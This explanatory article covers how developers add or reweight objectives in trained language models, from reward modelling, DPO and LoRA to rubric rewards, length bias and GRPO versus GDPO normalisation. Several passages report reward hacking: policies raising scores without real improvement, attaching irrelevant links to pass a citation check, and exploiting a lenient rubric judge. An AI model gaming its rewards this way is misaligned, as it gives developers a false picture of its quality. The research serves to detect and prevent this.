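# Adding and reweighting objectives in trained language models without full retraining

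## What it means to add or reweight an objective

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and produces an answer by drawing tokens one after another. In machine learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text, then use a second, much smaller round of training, called post-training, to make its answers more useful to people. A useful answer helps the person who asked, does no harm, and isn't too long. Each of these qualities, measured by its own score, is an objective. Any model in public use strikes some balance between its objectives, even if nobody specified that balance explicitly.

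Reweighting changes the balance among the objectives a model was trained on, while adding an objective brings in a quality that earlier training did not score at all. Retraining from the start would achieve either, but it would take a great deal of computation. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and have been trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of fine-tuning experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines. This is why there is interest in keeping nearly all of that training and altering a small part of it. Even a small alteration can cause problems, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

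### How a model comes by its objectives

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Trainers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each successive token in those answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), illustrates the overall effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B continues with text about governors, executive orders and gambling law, while the post-trained Tülu 3 405B names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the basic question-and-answer format. It trains the model token by token on examples of what to write, so it provides no information about what to avoid or how much worse one answer is than another.

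People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and developers fit a reward model to these picks. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to picks by assuming that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the observed picks as likely as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which the reward model starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with one extra layer on top that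 outputs the reward. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, a reward has no natural zero, and adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted picks unchanged.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work as a judge. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the ones that score well. Developers hold this process back with a KL penalty, a cost on moving the answer probabilities away from those of the reference model, which is the trained model from which the change starts. If p is an answer's probability under the reference model and q its probability under the new one, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the new model's own answers, and training maximises

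average reward − β × KL divergence.

A larger β keeps the language model closer to its starting point and reduces the reward's influence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, and raises the probability of answers that beat the prediction. It stops pushing an answer's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, so that no single update moves the model far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy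 according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead draws a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This normalisation causes problems when the reward is a sum of several rewards.

The policy that these algorithms are groping toward has an exact formula. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best trade between reward and KL penalty is

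q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy thus keeps the habits of the reference model and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For a real language model the sum in Z(x) runs over far too many answers to compute.

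Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids computing that sum. Solving the formula for the reward gives r as β·log(q/p) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term, which contains Z, cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a training loss that needs only pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. With β = 1, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one implies an 80% chance that a person picks the preferred answer. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The 2023 experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Multi-Objective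 Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that DPO on a fixed set of pairs overfits fairly quickly, which is why newer online versions sample fresh answers from the current model and label them with reward models.

Any of these methods can update either all parameters or only an adapter, a small set of added parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the reference model. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the stored file for each variant from 350 GB to 35 MB. Developers can add BA into W when using the model and subtract it again to switch tasks.

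Later work has mostly supported LoRA. Thinking Machines found that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, provided that the adapter covers all layers and not just the attention layers that Hu and colleagues had used. It falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. They attribute the reinforcement learning result to each answer's reward carrying only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides some 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. However, those were mathematics problems with correct answers, which is an easier setting than conflicting objectives. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different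 structures, so two models with equal test scores are not necessarily interchangeable.

### Weights, sums and the Pareto front

With several objectives there are several rewards, r₁ to r_K, and something has to turn them into the one number that training needs. Preference weights do this. They are non-negative numbers w₁ to w_K that sum to one and express how much each objective counts. The weighted sum is

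R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + w_K·r_K(x, y),

and the typical approach, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, set it out, is to put R where the single reward stood and train as before.

The weights on two objectives set how much of a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. At 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity, one point of helpfulness makes up for four lost points of brevity. Gupta and colleagues like weights that sum to one because people can read them as percentages, but that reading is a little misleading, since the results need not split 80 to 20. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran PPO on a toy task where an agent earns one reward for fishing and another for gathering wood. They used weighted sums from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1, and the solutions did not follow the weights because one of the two rewards dominated.

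Researchers use the Pareto front to compare policies without fixing weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) defines it through average rewards. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the average rewards of all such policies form the front. At any point on the front, no objective can improve unless another gets worse. If we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that maximises a weighted sum with all weights above zero always lies on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the policy may not lie on the front, because another policy could do better on the ignored objective without doing worse on the rest.

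The length of the front depends on how much the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues took answers from a model not yet trained for either objective and checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree half the time. On HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on 26% of pairs, so improving one usually worsens the other. For summaries, quality and faithfulness to the source agreed on 43.6%, close to unrelated. With a similar pair of summary rewards, even training a separate model for every setting of the weights produced only a narrow spread of results, because there was little trade-off for the weights to control.

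A common single-number measure of a front is its hypervolume, the size of the region between the front and a fixed reference point. Suppose three policies have average rewards (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each policy covers the rectangle between its point and the origin. Counting overlaps once, the rectangles cover three columns of width 1 and heights 3, 2 and 1, for a total area of 6. Without the middle policy the area would be 5, so hypervolume increases when a policy fills a gap in the front as well as when the front moves outward. It also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−1, −1), the same three policies cover an area of 13, so hypervolumes from papers that use different reference points can't be compared.

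### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is decent and medium-length, B is thorough and long, and C is one unhelpful line. With β = 1, replacing r with the weighted sum R in the formula for the best policy gives the last two columns.

| Answer | Reference probability | Helpfulness reward | Brevity reward | New probability, weights 0.5/0.5 | New probability, weights 0.8/0.2 |
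|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

At equal weights, the weighted rewards are 0.8, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.23, 2.72 and 2.72. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 1.11, 0.82 and 0.54, and dividing by their total, 2.47, gives new probabilities of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. These are close to the reference probabilities because the three weighted rewards are nearly equal. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity, the weighted rewards become 0.8, 1.6 and 0.4, and B becomes more probable than A. Average helpfulness rises from 1.02 to 1.33, and average brevity falls from 0.80 to 0.51.

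Answer A shows a limit of weighted sums. Neither B nor C beats it on both objectives, so it is Pareto-optimal among single answers. But no weighted sum ranks A first, because its weighted reward is 0.8 whatever the weights, while the better of B and C always reaches at least 1. A lies on a non-convex part of the front, below the straight line from B to C. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states more generally that sums with fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex fronts. A's probability of 0.45 at equal weights is due entirely to the reference model. Lowering β to 0.1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35.

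Whether this is a real loss depends on whether one looks at average scores or at what each user receives. A policy that gives B half the time and C half the time averages 1 on both objectives, which is better than A on both. But each user gets only one answer, so half would get the long one and half the useless one, whereas A would give everybody something tolerable. Using the KL penalty also means accepting a lower average score. Mixing B and C roughly evenly would match the 1.02 for helpfulness in the equal-weights column and raise brevity to 0.98. The penalised policy doesn't do this because it would mean never giving A, which has half the probability under the reference model. Closeness to the reference model is in effect another objective, with β as its weight.

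### Why adding is harder than reweighting

Reweighting requires little that is new, because the reward models exist and the starting model already produces answers that differ on the objectives in question. In the formula, changing the weights multiplies each answer's probability by exp(change in weighted reward / β) and normalises again. When the weights change from 0.5/0.5 to 0.8/0.2, the weighted reward changes by 0 for A, +0.6 for B and −0.6 for C. Multiplying the first set of new probabilities by the resulting factors of 1, 1.82 and 0.55, then normalising, gives the second set. This doesn't require going back to the original reference model, so a model that already balances its objectives can serve as the reference model for the next change.

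Now suppose the developer also wants answers to cite their sources. No existing reward model scores this, so the formula is missing a score for every answer. Adding the objective also means reweighting the others, because the weights must sum to 1. If the new objective gets a weight of 0.2, the weights on helpfulness and brevity drop from 0.5 to 0.4 each, which weakens both by a fifth relative to the KL penalty. The KL penalty can't be relied on to protect the old objectives if the developer trains on the new reward alone, because it penalizes departures from the reference model whether or not they reduce helpfulness.

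The other obstacle is that the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that starts out very unlikely needs a much larger reward. If a well-sourced answer D has a reference probability of 0.0001, against 0.5 for A, its weighted reward has to exceed A's by about 8.5 points (at β = 1) before the two become equally likely. The rewards in the table are too small for that. Lambert makes the practical version of this point, that reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a strong starting model. *DeepSeekMath* reports some evidence from one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of the samples was right. Training had apparently made good answers more frequent without adding answers the model could not already produce. This 2024 result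 covers one kind of task and may not carry over to style, but it suggests checking first whether the model ever produces the desired behaviour, and supplying supervised examples if it does not.

Papers blur the distinction between adding and reweighting when they report success on "unseen preferences". He and colleagues use the phrase for new weightings of objectives that their model had already been trained on. Lee and colleagues also try something closer to an addition. They take a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and only change the prompt, replacing harmlessness with humour. They compare it with the untrained starting model under the same prompt and with a model that was trained on humour. Both comparisons are sensible tests of any claim to have added an objective without full retraining, since a method that cannot beat the untrained model has added nothing.

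### Where the change can be made

Training a separate model for each balance of objectives soon becomes impractical. If the weights sum to one and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 settings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. Developers can add or reweight an objective in four places, and how they handle the many possible settings depends on which place they choose.

- They can fine-tune the model, or an adapter for it, on one weighted sum, and get one model with one balance.
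- They can train a weight-conditioned model, a single model that accepts the preference weights as an input, often as a line of text in front of the prompt.
- They can train one specialist per objective (a copy of the model, or an adapter for it, that learns from that objective only) and average the specialists' parameters in chosen shares, the merge coefficients.
- They can use a decoding-time method, which changes the choice of words during generation and leaves the base model's parameters fixed, as *MAVIS* (2025) does.

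## Turning a new goal into a reward signal

A new objective first needs a way to score any answer the model might write. Developers can have people compare or rate answers, write a program that checks them, or have a language model grade them against written criteria. Any such score only approximates the quality the developer wants, so a model in training may find ways to raise the score without improving that quality, which is known as reward hacking.

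### Sources of reward

Preference pairs suit objectives that people can recognise more easily than define, such as clarity or warmth. Annotators choose between answers as in ordinary post-training, but judge them only on that objective. Liu and colleagues describe a setup in which each pair carries one label per objective, so an answer can win on clarity and lose on brevity, and each objective gets its own reward model. The reward reflects whatever annotators are told to look for. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators with software experience to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those code pairs alone picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time on one coding test, where guessing would get 50%.

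With attribute ratings, annotators grade each answer on several qualities, and the reward model learns to predict the grades. The human-labelled HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA include ratings for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Ratings record how much better one answer is than another, which a simple preference label does not. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of answers graded 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair graded 2 and 3. But good human ratings are hard to collect at scale and ratings from language models are often poor, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on preferences,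 and got its best model by combining the two approaches.

Automatic checks require the fewest resources where they apply. A program can count words, run test cases or compare a final answer with the known one. If the objective is to cite sources, a program can confirm that a citation is present and its link opens, but it can't easily check whether the page supports the claim. A policy trained on that check alone could learn to attach irrelevant links.

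Rubrics cover qualities that no simple program can test. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = (w₁·c₁ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. These weights sit inside a single objective and are separate from the preference weights between objectives. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one therefore scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. An automatic check is the special case with one criterion.

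In one study, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. One generic list for all prompts worked less well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call such a fixed set of principles a constitution. A fixed set may still be enough for an objective like citing sources, which requires much the same thing for every question, whereas a medical answer needs specific facts.

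Models can also write rubrics. In a smaller experiment with 3,500 prompts, Gunjal and colleagues tested the resulting policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria. The policy trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and the one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. The score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, and to 23.9% when the judge had no rubric. Developers who already have preference pairs can also derive criteria from them. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, while *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge on such pairs.

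The weak point is often the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria, but GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were too generous. They then trained a policy in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as newly satisfied, all three frontier models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, which is a good reason to put one requirement in each criterion.

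A strong judge can't make up for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the stronger judge was used in training, frontier models preferred the trained policy if they had the rubric and the original policy if they didn't. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a vague criterion that asked for a definition of convergence, and an incorrect definition got full marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial remedy that adds little overhead. It leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any particular one. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best.

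### Separate reward models or one with several outputs

The simplest arrangement is a separate reward model for each objective. Adding an objective such as clarity then means training one more model, without changing the others. However, every reward model has to score every answer while the language model is being trained, which takes a lot of compute if each has billions of parameters. The alternative is to share one large network, the backbone, and attach a small output layer, called a head, for each objective.

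Wang, Xiong and colleagues applied this idea to 19 objectives in ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model. They kept an 8-billion-parameter backbone fixed and fitted a single linear layer to predict ratings from 8 datasets. Since the backbone never changed, they could save its internal features once and fit the layer on a CPU. Adding another objective would require only ratings for that objective and one more column in the linear layer, and the existing 19 scores would not change. However, if the fixed features lack information about a new objective, such as clarity, a linear layer can't recover it. ArmoRM also has a gating network that sets the weights on the objectives based on the prompt, and this network would need retraining to handle a twentieth objective.

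Zhang, Liu and colleagues train the backbone as well. One head learns from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, the other learns from ratings through squared error, and the two losses are added. The pairs and ratings can come from different prompts, so plentiful pairs help make up for scarce ratings. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Training a pairwise model and an attribute model separately and combining their scores was less reliable. At picking the best of several answers, the combination did worse than the pairwise model alone because the attribute model was weak. Joint training complicates adding an objective later. A developer can either freeze the backbone and fit only a new head, as with ArmoRM, or train the backbone again, which can shift the old scores, so all of them need to be rechecked.

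*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) replaces scoring with classification. Each head sorts an answer into levels, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, and outputs a probability for each level. The policy's prompt contains a tag with the desired level, and the reward depends on the probability the head assigns to that level. An answer can therefore lose reward by being more helpful than requested. MOSLIM standardises the outputs so they can be added across objectives, and skips any objective the prompt doesn't mention.

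The heads were trained on about 65,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, and 3,000 from UltraSafety. With only four categories, reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters identified the level correctly for 92–96% of answers. With 50 categories (five levels of helpfulness, five of honesty and two of harmlessness, in all combinations), accuracy was only 29–38%, which is much better than guessing but too low for fine control. The policy's helpfulness score also fell, from 3.54 with four categories to 3.14 with 50. Still, in a test of another policy trained with 50 categories, raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 increased the measured score from 2.5 to 3.8, although harmlessness moved only from 0.72 to 0.77. Adding an objective to MOSLIM would require rated examples, a new head and further training to teach the policy what the new tag means. The MOSLIM experiments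 trained all three objectives together and did not test adding one later.

### How much data, and how accurate the rewards are

*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the most useful figures on how training data affects a reward model. Three to five people judged each of the 40,476 response pairs in its dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of this dataset and on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data, then measured how often each resulting reward model preferred the correct answer on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs good answers with copies that contain small planted errors. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

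| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| All English subsets | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The full dataset did no better than the science subset, which is an eighth of its size. So a few thousand careful labels can be enough to start with, at least for a large model, and the choice of pairs seems to matter more than their number. These labels express overall preference, though, and a single objective could be easier or harder to learn. Even the best model in the table gets more than one in six RM-Bench pairs wrong. Having a reward model write a critique before it scores, and averaging 32 such scores, raised the best results to 85.5% and 78.6%. But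 each critique takes over 100 times as much computation as an ordinary reward, which makes this method hard to use in reinforcement learning.

Rubrics can also make a judge more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size compared pairs of medical answers more accurately when given a rubric specific to the prompt, and small judges improved the most. The reward model in *OpenRubrics* beat baselines of the same size by 8.4% across several benchmarks.

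### Checks before training

Public benchmarks don't measure a new objective, so the developer needs held-out pairs of answers labeled for that objective, on prompts the reward model has not seen. Ideally, the answers come from the reference model, since the new policy will start from that model.

A reward can be accurate and still duplicate an existing one. To check for this, the developer scores several answers per prompt with all the reward models and correlates the score differences between answers to the same prompt. Raw scores are less suitable because a Bradley-Terry reward can have a different arbitrary offset for each prompt. If the clarity reward correlates almost perfectly with helpfulness, it adds little, while a strong negative correlation suggests a trade-off. In ArmoRM, most objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the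 verbosity reward from each objective's reward, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset.

Reward models deserve a separate check for length bias. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that reward models trained on preferences about single aspects tend to favour longer answers regardless of quality. RM-Bench tests for this with short and long versions of the same answers. The English model from *HelpSteer3-Preference* ranked a short correct answer above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, which helps to explain its lead on RM-Bench.

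Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a language model to pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from 171 to 477 words on average. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose training data had been curated to remove the preference for length, penalised them so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Opening a correct answer with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" also reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

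### A clarity reward that is mostly a length reward

Suppose a developer trains a clarity reward on preference pairs and tests it on 1,000 held-out pairs. In most of these, people found the longer answer clearer, perhaps because it included an example. For simplicity, the two answers in each pair either have equal length or differ by 100 words.

| Held-out pairs | Number | Reward model correct | Accuracy |
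|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer answer is longer | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| Clearer answer is shorter | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Equal length | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 739 | 73.9% |

The overall accuracy of 73.9% is weak evidence that the reward model judges clarity, because a rule that always picks the longer answer, and flips a coin when the lengths are equal, would get about 750 pairs right without reading either answer. On the equal-length pairs, where the reward model can use only clarity, it gets 55%. With 100 such pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this could easily be chance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the related point that a length-biased model trivially scores well on pairs where the preferred answer is longer, which makes that half of the test less informative.

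Real datasets may have few pairs of equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gets around this with a regression that uses all the pairs,

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·Δ.

For the clarity example, P is the probability that the reward model prefers the clearer answer, and Δ is the number of extra words in that answer. The table gives β₀ ≈ 0.2 and β₁ ≈ 0.03. At equal length (Δ = 0), the estimated accuracy is σ(0.2), or 55%. An extra 100 words adds 3 to the right-hand side, far more than the 0.2 from clarity. A positive β₁ alone is not enough reason to reject a reward model. On one set of ethical questions, all the reward models in that study preferred longer answers, yet their accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their raw accuracy.

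Even if the developer's labels are accurate, the reward model can learn to rely on length when length predicts which answer people chose. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* divides the pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer and samples equally from the two groups. Length alone then no longer predicts the preferred answer, so the reward model has to learn from other differences between the answers.

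Subtracting a penalty for length is simpler but riskier. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, because training leads the model to produce answers outside that set.

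They recommend testing the reward on the answers it scores highest, which a developer can do before any training through best-of-N sampling. The reference model writes N answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The developer then compares the top-scoring answers with the average answer on correctness, length, confidence and flattery. If the clarity reward's top-scoring answers are twice as long as the average answer and readers don't find them any clearer, the reward isn't ready for training.

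## Combining several rewards into one training signal

Once each objective has a reward that passes its checks, the developer can train on a weighted sum of the rewards. However, a weight of 0.5 seldom gives an objective half the influence on the model, because rewards differ in scale, in how much they vary between answers, and in how easily a model can raise them.

### Why equal weights rarely give equal influence

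In the earlier example, answers A (decent, medium-length), B (thorough, long) and C (one unhelpful line) have helpfulness rewards of 0.8, 2 and 0 and brevity rewards of 0.8, 0 and 2. If the developer starts grading helpfulness out of 20 instead of 2, the helpfulness rewards become 8, 20 and 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the combined rewards are 4.4, 10 and 1, so B wins by a wide margin. Weights of 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.09 for brevity would produce the same balance on the old scale.

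Learned rewards also differ in scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if annotators pick the more helpful answer 95% of the time, the two answers' helpfulness rewards differ by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points. If they pick the warmer answer only 60% of the time, because warmth is harder to judge, the warmth rewards differ by 0.4 points. With equal weights, the difference in helpfulness then changes the combined reward about seven times as much as the difference in warmth, even if users care about both equally.

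In GRPO, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of those answers, so a reward that gives them all the same score has no effect, whatever its weight. *Two is better than one* (2026) points out that when developers add two rewards without rescaling them, the one with the larger standard deviation dominates, and the other loses influence by the ratio of the standard deviations. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards, in which one reward accounts for 91% of the variance of the total.

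Rescaling rewards does not correct for one being easier to learn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under the limit. Both rewards were 0 or 1 and had the same weight. Writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems, and within about 100 training steps the model had almost a full score for length, while its score for correctness had fallen.

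### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA, proposed GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) in January 2026. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward and then adds. For reward k, the advantage of an answer is

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k),

and the combined advantage is

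A = w₁·A₁ + … + w_K·A_K.

The last step normalizes A over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This stops the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

The smallest example has two yes/no rewards and two sampled answers. Suppose the first answer gets neither reward and the second gets one, so the totals are (0, 1). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer gets both rewards, the totals are (0, 2). The deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO computes advantages for each reward separately and adds them. Before the batch step, its advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 if the second answer gets one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41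 if it gets both.

With only two answers per prompt, GDPO changes how much a prompt counts relative to other prompts, but not which answer scores higher. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can separate answers with equal totals, such as when two answers satisfy only the first requirement and a third satisfies only the second. This is wrong when the requirements are weighted equally. The normalised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first requirement and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so each answer's total is zero.

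GDPO helps more by removing differences in scale between rewards. The table gives the advantages for answers A, B and C when the rewards have equal weights and the model samples each answer once. The GDPO column again leaves out the batch step.

| Answer | GRPO | GRPO, helpfulness graded out of 20 | GDPO, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.15 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.58 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.58 | −0.91 | 0.07 |

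Under GRPO, changing the scale makes training discourage answer C instead of encouraging it. GDPO gives the same advantages on both scales. These advantages are small because helpfulness and brevity almost cancel for these answers. GRPO produces large advantages because it divides the small differences in total reward by their spread, which is also small.

GDPO still uses a weighted sum, but dividing each reward by its standard deviation for the prompt also divides its weight w_k by that amount. These effective weights vary between prompts and change during training, so the exact formula for the best policy under a fixed weighted sum no longer describes the policy that training moves toward. If a developer had measured that one point of helpfulness is worth four points of brevity, GDPO would not preserve that ratio.

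*BalCapRL*, a paper from Apple (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), proves that when GRPO adds continuous rewards before normalising them, an answer's advantage depends on its rewards only through their total, so GRPO can't distinguish different trade-offs with the same total. This is a weaker argument for GDPO than it looks, because a weighted sum is meant to treat equal totals as equally good. Doing so causes trouble when the units don't match and the total doesn't express what the developer wants. Still, the paper found that normalising each reward separately improved results when training models to write image captions with rewards for accuracy, completeness and language quality.

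### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. The tool-calling task has a reward between −3 and 3 for calling the right functions with the right parameters, and a 0/1 reward for correct output format. The mathematics task uses the correctness and length rewards described above, and the table shows results on AIME, a competition for strong school students. The coding task has separate rewards for passing test cases, staying within the length limit and running without errors.

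| Task | Model | Accuracy or tests passed, GRPO | Accuracy or tests passed, GDPO | Format or length, GRPO | Format or length, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% correct format |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-Instruct-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% correct format |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% too long |
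| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% too long |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% too long |
| CodeContests | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% too long | 15.8% too long |

On CodeContests, GDPO also cut the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile from 3.9% to 2.5%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter math model, GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs.

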